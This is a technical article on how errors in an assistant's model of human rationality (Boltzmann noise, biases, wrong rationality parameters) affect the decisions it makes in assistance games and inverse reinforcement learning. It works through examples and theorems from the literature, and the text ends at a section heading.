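# Which errors in modeling human rationality change an assistant's decisions

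## How an assistant gets from a person's behaviour to a decision

Many artificial assistants, such as robot arms that people steer and programs that complete code, have to infer what a person wants from what the person does. To do this, they need an assumption about how wants lead to actions, known as a human model (many papers say "behavioural model"). Someone who fetches an onion probably has a use for it, but people also act from habit, make slips and misjudge their tools, and an assistant that ignores this will sometimes infer the wrong goal. Researchers call any difference between the model and the person's real behaviour misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, hold that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of it. Whether a particular error does harm depends on how the assistant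 uses what it observes to decide what to do.

### States, actions and rewards

When a robot helps a person cook dinner, the *state* is everything about the kitchen that affects what can happen next, such as which vegetables are on the counter, whether the stove is lit, and where the person and the robot stand. An *action* is one move, such as fetching an onion or heating stock. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state after an action. For example, stock usually heats, but the gas may be off. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, high when the step makes progress on the meal the person wants and negative when it wastes food or time. The *discount factor*, γ, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of a reward now. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

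Everything in that list except the policy makes up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential decisions. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function behind observed behaviour.

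### The assistance game

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) model an assistant that helps a person whose goal it never sees. The person picks a goal at the start of each episode, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to find, and the assistant observes the state and every action the person takes. The person's policy "need not be optimal in any sense". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), recasts the problem as a game in which the person and the assistant earn the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. The earlier model treats the person as part of the assistant's environment, while the game makes the person a player with a reason to teach the assistant.

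Both formulations now go by the name *assistance game*. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write it as follows. A set of reward parameters, θ, encodes what the person wants. At each step the person takes an action a_H and the assistant an action a_R, both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the state changes. The person's policy is π_H(a_H | s, θ), the probability of each action given the state and the goal. The assistant's policy is π_R(a_R | h), where h is the history of states and actions so far; θ does not appear in it, because the assistant cannot see θ. A single number measures how well the pair does:

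J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

The *best response* to a given π_H is the assistant policy with the highest J. If the designers assume the wrong π_H, the assistant computes a best response to that assumed policy instead of the person's actual one.

An assistant can share a person's reward function without sharing their tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot watching someone's morning routine should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

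The simplest version of the game has one round, which is enough to show how the assistant reasons. The person sees θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs who play this round many times while θ changes.

### From an onion to a pot of stock

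First the assistant needs a human model. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

A person who behaves this way is *Boltzmann-rational*: better actions are more likely, but the person sometimes makes mistakes. The number β is the rationality level. An action worth one unit more than another is e^β times as likely, or about 2.7 times at β = 1 and 20 times at β = 3. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person takes only the best action, or chooses evenly among the best if several tie. β has meaning only relative to the units of reward. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the product of β and the reward scale can be inferred from a person's choices, as Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*.

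Pitis also derives the formula from a short list of requirements, chiefly that the relative preference between two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. This requirement fails when some options are near-duplicates. If ten of eleven equally good replies are paraphrases of each other, the formula gives those ten a combined 91 per cent of the probability. The derivation concerns how an artificial agent ought to choose, so it is not evidence that people choose this way.

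The more serious limitation is that β describes only noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a single fixed β treats every departure from good choice as random, even though some are biases that push choices in a consistent direction. For example, people give too little weight to the future, or misunderstand how a robot arm responds to its controls. If a bias makes people more likely to choose the worse action, no positive β can reproduce it, because the formula always gives the better action the higher probability.

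The second step is to update beliefs about the goal. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule to reward functions, combining prior knowledge with the evidence in a person's actions:

P(θ | s, a) = P(θ) π_H(a | s, θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) π_H(a | s, θ′)

The human model supplies the term π_H. When there are two candidate goals, an action's *likelihood ratio* contains all the evidence the action gives about which goal the person has. This ratio is the probability of the action under one goal divided by its probability under the other.

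Third, the assistant takes the action with the highest expected value under the updated belief:

a_R = argmax over a′ of Σ_θ P(θ | s, a) Q(s, a, a′; θ)

In a longer game, the assistant must also weigh what it might learn by waiting or asking. Even so, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. Once the assistant has nothing more to observe, it does best by maximising the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by that belief.

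Invented numbers for the kitchen example illustrate the steps. The person wants either soup or salad, and the robot initially assigns each a probability of one half. If the person wants soup, fetching an onion is worth 2 and fetching lettuce is worth 0. If they want salad, the onion is worth 1 and the lettuce 2. After the person fetches an onion, the robot can either heat the stock or wait. Heating the stock gives a reward of 4 if the person wants soup and −6 if they want salad, while waiting gives 0.

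| Assumed β | Belief in soup after the onion | Expected reward from heating stock | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 | wait |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | −0.63 | wait |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.66 | heat |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.55 | heat |

The same evidence from the onion can leave the robot anywhere from undecided to nearly certain, depending on how reliable it assumes the person is. But its action changes only once, when its belief crosses 0.6.

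*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that in most current Bayesian methods the designer has to choose β, which sets how close to optimal the person is assumed to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption for a simulated robot in a navigation task in which the person was demonstrating in order to teach. The robot lost least at intermediate settings. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, while one that expects perfection may be unable to distinguish between many goals that share the same best path.

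*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) quantifies that second problem. Suppose a block placement is the only best move for the shape the person wants, but one of two best moves for another shape. As β grows, the likelihood ratio in favour of the shape the person wants never exceeds 2. A robot that initially gives that shape a probability of 1/4 therefore raises it to at most 0.4, and builds the wrong shape.

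### Two uses of one model

An assistant uses its model of a person to interpret past actions, as when the robot takes the onion as evidence that the person is making soup. It also uses the model to predict future actions, such as whether the person will take over at the stove once the stock is hot. The system that Laidlaw and colleagues built to help people construct houses in Minecraft uses its model for both, and it plans around the human actions it predicts.

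Both uses apply at once when the person knows that the assistant is watching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot assumes that the person makes whatever is worth most at that moment.

A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them and a mixed pair 1.00, so the robot's human model predicts that they will make two staples. But if they do, the robot will respond by making 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas a mixed pair leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. A sensible person therefore makes the mixed pair, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1 from the robot's response. The human model is wrong here because the person has considered how the robot will respond, not because they are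 irrational.

### Prediction, inference and decision error

An error in the human model can be measured at three points, and the measurements need not agree.

*Prediction error* is the gap between assumed and real behaviour. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which scores how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another:

D = Σ_a π_real(a | s, θ) log [ π_real(a | s, θ) / π_assumed(a | s, θ) ]

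The KL divergence from the person's actual policy to the assistant's model of it is zero when the two policies match, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to an action the person sometimes takes. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses both the worst case of this divergence over all states and possible goals, and its average over the states the person visits, given the person's true goal.

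*Inference error* is how far the inferred reward function is from the true one. Hong and colleagues measure it as the squared distance between the two functions' parameters.

*Decision error* is regret, the reward lost under the person's true reward function because the assistant did not take the best available action. Its size depends on what the assistant is compared with. Fern and colleagues compare the assistant with an oracle that knows the person's goal. Even an assistant with a perfect human model has some regret by that standard, because a few actions rarely settle what a person wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the person and assistant together with the best pair of policies in hindsight, so their measure also counts what the person could have done better. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the human model. An error in that model is a *decision-relevant error*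 if it leads the assistant to choose an action that it would not have chosen with the correct model.

In the kitchen example, the model that better predicts the person's behaviour leads to the worse decision. Suppose the person's real β is 1, and one designer assumes 3 while another assumes 0.1. The model with β = 0.1 predicts better whichever meal the person wants, with a KL divergence of 0.26 against 0.35 for soup and 0.09 against 0.27 for salad. Yet the robot with β = 3 acts exactly as it would with the correct model, both after an onion and after lettuce, while the robot with β = 0.1 waits after the onion and forgoes an expected reward of 1.66. KL divergence compares real and assumed behaviour for one goal at a time, but the robot infers the goal from how behaviour differs between goals, and at β = 0.1 the model predicts almost the same behaviour for soup-makers and salad-makers.

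A small error in predicting behaviour can also cause a large error in inferring reward, for a more general reason. Skalse and Abate proved that under any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann model, some very different reward functions lead to nearly identical policies. Because the assistant infers reward from policy, a slight mistake about behaviour may be enough to make it infer a very different reward function.

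*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) rejects plain distance between reward functions as a guide to whether a learned reward is safe to act on. Multiplying a reward function by a hundred moves it a long way but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If a reward function has tiny values, reversing every sign barely moves it, yet the best policy becomes the worst. The paper also rejects accuracy on test data as a guide, because an assistant that pursues the learned reward will reach situations unlike those in the test. Hong and colleagues add that some environments magnify small disagreements between two reward functions, so nobody can use the distance between parameters to bound the assistant's regret without knowing where it will work.

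Experiments provide some evidence of the same loose relationship. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested robots in a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. They scored the robots by regret, by the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and by the KL divergence between the behaviour those two rewards would produce. The KL divergence compares rewards through the behaviour they produce, so it does not score the human model. The three measures correlated relatively weakly (Cronbach's alpha was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), although all three favoured the same style of demonstration.

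The STARC distance, a better measure of inference error, closes part of the gap. It removes differences between two reward functions that cannot affect how they rank policies, rescales both to a common size, and then compares them. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so a small inference error on this scale guarantees that acting on the learned reward leads to little regret. However, the guarantee does not limit how far a small error in the human model can shift the inferred reward.

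## When a wrong belief about the person still gives the right action

An assistant often has only a few actions to choose from, but its belief about the person can take any value between 0 and 1, so many different beliefs lead to the same action. In the kitchen example, an error in the human model does harm only if it moves the robot's belief in soup across 0.6.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the person has one of two goals, θ1 or θ2, and the assistant can act on either. Let G1 be the reward gained by acting on θ1 instead of θ2 when θ1 is the person's goal, and G2 the reward gained by acting on θ2 instead of θ1 when θ2 is. After the assistant observes behaviour x, acting on θ1 has the higher expected reward when

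P(θ1 | x) G1 > P(θ2 | x) G2

By Bayes' rule, the odds P(θ1 | x) / P(θ2 | x) equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ = P(x | θ1) / P(x | θ2). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives the threshold rule. The assistant acts on θ1 when

log Λ > τ, where τ = log [P(θ2) / P(θ1)] + log (G2 / G1)

As long as the payoffs do not depend on what the person does next, the human model determines Λ, and the prior odds and payoffs determine the threshold τ. An error in the human model changes the action only if τ lies between the assumed value of log Λ and the correct one. In the kitchen example, τ is log (6/4), or 0.41. Seeing the onion gives a log Λ of 0.15 at β = 0.1, 1.2 at β = 1 and 3.0 at β = 3, so log Λ is below the threshold only at β = 0.1.

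When an error does change the action, the expected loss is the difference between P(θ1 | x) G1 and P(θ2 | x) G2, computed with the correct probabilities. The loss is zero if the correct log Λ equals the threshold, and it grows as the correct value moves away. The loss does not depend on how far the assumed value lies beyond the threshold, so a very wrong model causes no more loss than one that barely produces the wrong action.

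The rule is much older than assistance games. Psychologists use it in signal detection theory to describe how a listener decides whether a burst of noise contains a tone. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (v. Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) already calls it familiar.

### Tea or coffee

A person wants either tea or coffee. The assistant sees them pick tea and must later serve them a drink. Picking the drink they want is worth 1 more to the person than picking the other. The assistant gets 1 for serving the drink they want and 0 for serving the other.

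Under the Boltzmann model, a person who wants tea picks it with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), and a person who wants coffee picks tea with probability 1 / (e^β + 1). Picking tea therefore has a likelihood ratio of e^β, whose logarithm is β. If the assistant initially considers tea and coffee equally likely, τ is zero, and any positive β leads it to serve tea, whether its belief that the person wants tea is 0.51 or 0.99. The designer only has to be right that people pick what they want more often than what they do not want.

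Now suppose the assistant can ask which drink the person wants. Asking always leads to the right drink, but the interruption reduces the value by 0.2, so asking is worth 0.8. The expected value of serving tea without asking equals the probability the assistant assigns to the person wanting tea, so serving tea is better only if that probability exceeds 0.8. With even priors, this requires a β above log 4, or about 1.39. An assistant that assumes β = 2 assigns tea a probability of 0.88 and serves it, while one that assumes β = 0.5 assigns it 0.62 and asks.

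Overestimating β is the worse mistake in this example. If the person's true β is 0.5 and the assistant assumes 2, it serves tea and earns 0.62 instead of 0.80. If the true β is 2 and the assistant assumes 0.5, it asks needlessly and earns 0.80 instead of 0.88. A designer who knows that β is between 2 and 5 gains nothing here by measuring it more precisely, because the assistant serves tea throughout that range.

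*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut estimated from the text of an email how likely the user was to want an appointment, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Two threshold probabilities separated these responses, and users could set both. An unwanted calendar window is a greater nuisance to someone concentrating on another task, so the threshold for opening one should be higher at such times. The same overestimate of a user's interest can therefore be harmless at one moment and cause an interruption at another.

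So far the assistant has misjudged only how noisy the person is. Suppose instead that the tea was nearer than the coffee, and that nearness adds b = 2 to its appeal. The assistant knows that β is 2 but doesn't know about the effect of nearness. For a person who wants tea, tea has an appeal of 3 and coffee 0. For a person who wants coffee, tea has an appeal of 2 and coffee 1. The probability of picking tea is 0.998 for someone who wants tea and 0.881 for someone who wants coffee, so the true likelihood ratio is 1.13. Because the assistant leaves out nearness, it calculates a ratio of e², or 7.4.

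With even priors, the assistant still serves tea, which is the right choice. This holds however near the tea is, because a person who wants tea is always at least slightly more likely to pick it than a person who wants coffee. But if the assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that the person wants coffee, serving tea is the better choice only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 1.5. The assumed ratio is above that threshold but the true ratio is not, so the assistant serves tea when it should serve coffee.

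| Prior for coffee | Can it ask? | Assumed belief in tea, and action | Correct belief in tea, and best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 0.88, tea | 0.53, tea | 0 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.83, tea | 0.43, coffee | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.88, tea | 0.53, ask | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.83, tea | 0.43, ask | 0.37 |

The person's behaviour and the assistant's mistake are identical in all four rows. In the second row, the assistant earns 0.47 on average over the two drinks the person might pick. It would do better to ignore the person and always serve coffee, which earns 0.60. These results are for a single observation, and the same error can build up over many observations.

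If most decisions already fall on the right side of their thresholds, better beliefs will improve few of them. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested this with language models that had to decide how to work with unreliable partners. The experimenters gave the models exact Bayesian beliefs about each partner's reliability but let them choose their own actions. Most of the choices had been optimal without this help. With it, one model, Luna, corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and another, Haiku, corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Each had a net gain of one correct decision, out of 59 for Luna and 46 for Haiku. The new errors show that the models also had trouble turning a correct belief into the right action, so an assistant that calculates expected rewards properly would probably benefit more from correct beliefs than these models did.

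### Actions on a continuous scale

Some assistants choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how strongly to correct a driver's steering. For these assistants, almost any error in belief changes the action, but a small change may make the outcome only slightly worse.

Suppose the assistant stocks a cupboard with a mixture of tea and coffee. Let x be the share of tea, and let the reward be 1 − (x − θ)², where θ is 1 if the person wants tea and 0 if they want coffee. If the correct belief in tea is p, the expected reward is

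1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

This is highest at x = p. An assistant with the wrong belief q chooses x = q and loses (q − p)². If it assumes β = 1.9 when the true value is 2, it stocks 87.0 per cent tea instead of 88.1 per cent and loses about 0.0001. If it overlooks nearness, it stocks 88 per cent instead of 53 per cent and loses 0.12.

The same pattern appears wherever the expected reward V is smooth and has its peak at some x* inside the range of possible actions. The slope is zero at the peak, so for a small shift ε,

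V(x*) − V(x* + ε) ≈ ½ |V″(x*)| ε²

If an error in the human model shifts the action in proportion to the error's size, making the error ten times smaller makes the resulting loss in value a hundred times smaller. For a given shift in the action, the loss is proportional to the curvature V″.

A similar result holds for Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers a person who uses advice from an AI system but misjudges how it relates to what they already know. The paper expresses the effect of the advice as the most an ideal user could gain from it minus a penalty for using it wrongly. Under a Bregman loss, the penalty is the expected divergence between the best action and the one the person takes. If the penalty exceeds the possible gain, the person would do better without the advice, just as the assistant in the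 second row of the table would do better without watching the person.

Proofs in control theory bound how much a slightly wrong model can worsen a sequence of actions. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) studies controllers that fit a model to a physical system and then treat it as true. If the system is linear and its costs are quadratic, the extra cost grows with the square of the error in the model's parameters, provided the error is small. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), a quadratic bound requires the error to be at most 1/256 divided by the fifth power of a number that measures how costly the system is to control with a perfect model. If that number doubles, the permitted error shrinks by a factor of 32. Both results concern models of machines, and they carry over to models of people only where a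 small mistake about the person produces a small change in the action.

A simulation of AI assistance comes closer to that case. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026), an AI system planned its help for a simulated person over 600 steps, with one parameter deliberately wrong. The experimenters then ran the plan against the correct parameters, 80 times for each size of error. The plans held up under moderate errors. The paper attributes their value to avoiding severe mistakes about how pieces of information are correlated and how missing ones are filled in, rather than to getting every early action exactly right.

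### Flat maxima

Decision analysts call an optimum a flat maximum when the payoff hardly falls over a wide range around it. Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 24* (2006) gives an example from farming in Western Australia. The most profitable amount of lime for one acidic soil was 2.7 tonnes per hectare. Any amount from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes earned within 5 per cent of the maximum, while using none was far less profitable.

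The analysis by v. Winterfeldt and Edwards shows that flat maxima also arise when there are only two actions. Suppose a correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and that all degrees of belief in the first goal, from 0 to 1, are equally common. The best policy is to act on the first goal whenever belief in it exceeds 0.5, which scores 0.75 on average. Moving the cutoff to 0.25 or 0.75 lowers the average to 0.6875, a loss of about 8 per cent. Even drawing a new cutoff at random for every decision would lose less than 12 per cent.

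A distorted belief has the same effect as a misplaced cutoff. Suppose an assistant with a cutoff of 0.5 believes 0.5 whenever the correct belief is 0.25, and its errors preserve the order of its beliefs. It then acts like an assistant with correct beliefs and a cutoff of 0.25. Moving the cutoff by δ changes the action in a share δ of all decisions. The average loss in those decisions is also δ, because they lie close to the point where both actions are equally good. The total loss is therefore δ², which is quadratic even though each decision has only two possible actions.

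This flatness depends on how much the evidence reveals. The loss from a misplaced cutoff was smallest when the two stimuli were either very easy or very hard to tell apart, and largest at moderate difficulty. Errors in an assistant's model of a person should likewise matter least when the person's behaviour reveals their goal almost completely or hardly at all.

However, flat payoffs also affect the person whose behaviour the assistant observes. v. Winterfeldt and Edwards were chiefly worried that people in perception experiments lose so little by answering carelessly that their answers are a poor guide to what they perceived. In one of their calculations, a person whose cutoff drifts appears to have a sensitivity of 1.4 when it is really 2.0, but loses less than 10 per cent of the possible earnings. An assistant has the same problem when it observes people making choices that matter little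 to them.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a flat maximum in the weights that people give to different considerations, meaning that predictions lose little accuracy when the weights are near the best ones but not exactly right. In one test, the grades of 90 psychology students were predicted from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by other students. Predictions made with the best possible weights correlated 0.69 with the grades. Equal weights reached 0.60, and random weights with the correct signs averaged 0.51. Weights fitted by regression reached 0.57 on new data, and the human judges reached 0.33.

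An assistant's reward function often has this form too, as a weighted sum of features such as speed, cost and comfort, so the result suggests that the assistant can tolerate rough weights. Dawes requires that the signs of the weights be right and that the measures not be negatively correlated. If X and Y are standardised and uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y instead have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the scores falls to zero. This is a serious limitation for assistants, because the options worth considering often trade one advantage against another. When the faster route is also more expensive, the best choice depends on the relative weight of time and money.

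### Where small errors are expensive

A wrong model can change which action is best while barely changing the expected loss, or leave the best action the same while changing the expected loss a great deal. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, distinguish between decision robustness, where the best action stays the same, and loss robustness, where the expected loss stays the same. They compared 32 breast-cancer screening schedules, and the best one started at age 59 with a screen every 15 months. Slight changes to the model put a different schedule first, but similar schedules had almost the same expected loss, so the change hardly mattered.

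Watson and Holmes's method also indicates which actions deserve suspicion. Among all models within a small KL divergence of the original, they look for the one that gives an action the highest expected loss. To get that model, they multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(λ × loss) and rescale, which shifts probability towards the outcomes with the largest losses. For small λ, the expected loss rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss, so actions with rare but terrible outcomes are the most sensitive to errors in the model. In an invented decision about whether to fund a vaccine, keeping the existing treatment had a slightly lower expected loss but a much higher variance, and a tiny worst-case change to the model made vaccination the better choice. When Watson and Holmes perturbed the model at random instead, the existing treatment was still more likely to be the better choice.

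Lopsided payoffs make small errors harmful for the same reason. Suppose the choice is between two medicines instead of two drinks, where the right one is worth 1, the wrong one −99, and asking first is still worth 0.8. The assistant should ask unless its belief exceeds 0.998. If the true β is 5 and the assistant assumes 7, its belief is 0.9991 instead of 0.9933, and it gives the medicine without asking. This error of less than 0.006 in belief lowers the expected payoff by 0.47, but would not lower it at all with tea and coffee.

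Irreversible actions multiply the loss. Suppose the assistant orders 250 cups of one drink and cannot return them. With a prior of 0.6 for coffee and the tea nearer, the expected loss of 0.14 per cup becomes 35 for the whole order. An assistant that could switch after the first complaint would lose at most one cup. But high stakes can also lead an assistant with the wrong model to act cautiously. If it could ask a question before ordering, at a loss of 0.2, it would ask even at its inflated belief of 0.83, because it would still expect to waste 42 cups by guessing.

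Choosing wrongly in a near-tie can lose a lot when the stakes are high. Suppose the correct probability that the person wants tea is 0.49, but the assistant believes it is 0.51. It serves the wrong drink, for an expected loss of 0.02 when the right drink is worth 1. The same error in a choice worth 10,000 loses 200. As v. Winterfeldt and Edwards point out, multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the percentage loss unchanged, so a small percentage loss may still be a large loss of money or health.

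A designer could test for this by varying the human model and checking whether the action changes, but the result depends on which alternatives the test includes. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, question whether KL divergence is the right way to choose them, and doubt that Watson and Holmes's approach extends beyond decisions with two options. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) objects that such tests often start from a model with strong assumptions and relax them only modestly. In the tea example, with a prior of 0.6 for coffee, a designer who tries every β from 0.5 to 5 will find that the assistant always serves tea. The decision looks secure, but the correct action is to serve coffee. The test misses this because no value of β represents the effect of nearness.

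## Which behaviour errors provably leave the best policy unchanged

A test that tries only some alternatives can miss the error that matters, so a complete answer has to consider every way the person might really behave. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives such an answer for the three human models that researchers use most. The paper assumes that the assistant can observe the person for an unlimited time, so none of the assistant's mistakes come from too little data.

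### What makes an error harmless

Call the assumed human model f and the person's real way of behaving g. Each turns a reward function into a policy. The person's true reward R* produces the policy g(R*). The assistant observes this policy in full and settles on a reward R_H that would produce the same policy under its own model:

f(R_H) = g(R*)

Usually many rewards satisfy this equation, and nothing ensures that the assistant picks a good one. Skalse and Abate therefore call f robust to g only if, for every R*, every R_H that satisfies the equation is equivalent to R*. They also require that f recover an equivalent reward from a person who behaves as f predicts, and that g never produce a policy that f cannot explain.

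Two rewards can be equivalent in two senses. They have the same optimal policies if the same policies earn the most under both, and they have the same ordering if they rank all policies identically. Having the same optimal policies is enough if the assistant can carry out the best policy, but the ordering matters when that policy is unavailable. Suppose a person prefers soup to salad and salad to toast, while the inferred reward puts toast above salad. The assistant correctly serves soup when there is some, but when the soup runs out it serves toast, even though the person would prefer salad.

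### Changes to a reward that leave the ranking alone

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when three operations, in some combination, turn one into the other.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, for example by making soup worth 20 and salad 10 instead of 2 and 1.

*Potential shaping* attaches a number Φ(s) to each state, pays γΦ for entering the state and charges Φ for leaving it:

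R2(s, a, s′) = R1(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the state with a chopped onion on the board has a potential of 10, all other states have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Chopping the onion now adds 9 to the reward. Using it one step later subtracts 10, which discounts to 9 at the time of chopping, so the two cancel. They also cancel if the onion lies on the board for an hour, because each step of waiting adds 9 and subtracts 10.

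*Redistribution over next states* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose that turning the knob lights the stove with probability 0.8. A reward of 5 for a lit stove and 0 for a failure averages 4, and so does a reward of 0 for a lit stove and 20 for a failure. A person with the first reward wants the stove to light and a person with the second wants it to fail, but both have equally good reason to turn the knob.

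The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards for individual transitions, where each weight is the discounted frequency with which the policy makes that transition. Because the sum is linear, two rewards can rank all policies alike only if the totals under one are a positive multiple of the totals under the other, plus a constant. Scaling accounts for the multiple and shaping for the constant. Counting dimensions then shows that shaping and redistribution are the only ways to change a reward without changing any total. If only the optimal policies have to stay the same, one can also change how bad the inferior actions are, as long as they all remain worse than the best.

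These operations give a test of robustness. If f works when it is correct, it is robust to g exactly when the person always behaves as f predicts for some reward equivalent to their own. For example, a wrong β is harmless because changing β has the same effect on behaviour as changing the scale of the reward.

### What the common models tolerate

Skalse and Abate study the Boltzmann model, the assumption that people choose perfectly, and *maximum causal entropy*. Under this last model, the person maximises expected reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of their choices at every step. For a single choice with no later consequences, it gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann model with β = 1/α.

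| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | any, provided the person's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the best ones | a wrong β only |
| Perfect optimality | none | none (the ordering is lost even without an error) |
| Maximum causal entropy | those where the behaviour fits some reward with the same optimal policies | a wrong α only |

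The Boltzmann model tolerates so much in the middle column because of how an assistant inverts it. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives

Q_H(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + a constant for each state

so the assistant ranks the actions in each state by how often the person takes them. If someone makes soup 50 per cent of the time, salad 30 per cent and toast 20 per cent, an assistant with β = 1 infers that soup is worth 0.51 more than salad and 0.92 more than toast. Both gaps may be quite wrong. As long as soup really is best, the assistant will still make soup.

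Many kinds of unreliable people pass this test. One takes the best of four actions 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. Another makes more mistakes in the garage than in the kitchen. A third makes more mistakes when the stakes are high, but still chooses the best action more often than any other single action. With unlimited data, an assistant that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person finds the best policy for all of them without knowing which one it is watching. The theorem also requires the person to take every action occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an unobserved action as very rare, which would make this requirement harmless.

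The assumption of unlimited data matters, however. If a human in a given state chooses the best action 35 per cent of the time and the runner-up 33 per cent, the assistant needs about 6,800 observations of that state before the gap is twice its standard error.

The nearness of the tea fails the test because it leads even a person who wants coffee to pick tea most of the time. The assistant then infers that tea is worth 1 more to them than coffee, when it is worth 1 less. If nearness is worth only 0.5 rather than 2, the assistant correctly infers that this person prefers coffee, though by 0.5 instead of 1. But someone who prefers coffee by 0.3 would still usually pick tea. The theorem covers every possible reward function, so a bias of this kind fails at any size. It is more useful for a designer to know that a constant pull towards one option reverses the inferred preference only for people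 whose real preference is weaker than the pull.

#### Why the full ordering is harder to keep

A Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour determines their reward up to shaping and redistribution. The only other operation that preserves the ordering is scaling, so a wrong β is the only harmless error. The error in β can differ between reward functions, so people with different goals can be reliable to different degrees, but it has to be the same in every state.

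Suppose a person has β = 3 at the stove and β = 1 at the chopping board, and the two tasks do not affect each other. A mistake lowers their reward by 1 at the stove and by 2 at the board. An assistant that assumes β = 1 everywhere sees that they rarely make mistakes at the stove and infers losses of 3 and 2. It still knows the right action in both places. But if it has time to help with only one task, it will help at the stove, where its help is worth half as much as at the board.

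A wrong β is also harmless only if the assistant infers the whole reward function. Many designers set part of it by hand, such as a penalty for the robot's energy use. If coffee is worth 1 to the person, and the assistant infers 2 because it assumes half the true β, it will fetch the coffee even when the energy penalty is 1.5. The error doubles the inferred part of the reward but not the penalty, so the assistant wrongly ranks fetching the coffee above not fetching it.

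#### Why perfect optimality leaves no room for error

An assistant that expects perfect choices learns only which actions the person takes in each state, since a perfect chooser may break ties in any proportion. With one state and three actions, there are seven possible sets of best actions, and so seven groups of reward functions that share their optimal policies. Each set matches one group, so any error that changes the set of actions taken leads the assistant to the wrong group. If someone making soup picks up onions but once picks up a lettuce by mistake, the assistant has to conclude that lettuce is just as good as onion. The assistant cannot learn the full ranking of policies even from a perfect person, because seven sets of actions cannot distinguish between infinitely many rankings of policies that mix the three actions.

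The same reasoning applies to any human model. Skalse and Abate proved that a model that works when it is correct will also work despite some errors if and only if it predicts different behaviour for some rewards that the assistant doesn't need to distinguish. For example, the Boltzmann model predicts different behaviour for two people who agree on the best dish but disagree about the worst. An assistant that only needs to know the best dish can get these predictions wrong and still choose correctly.

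#### Why a noisy model does not cover every kind of noise

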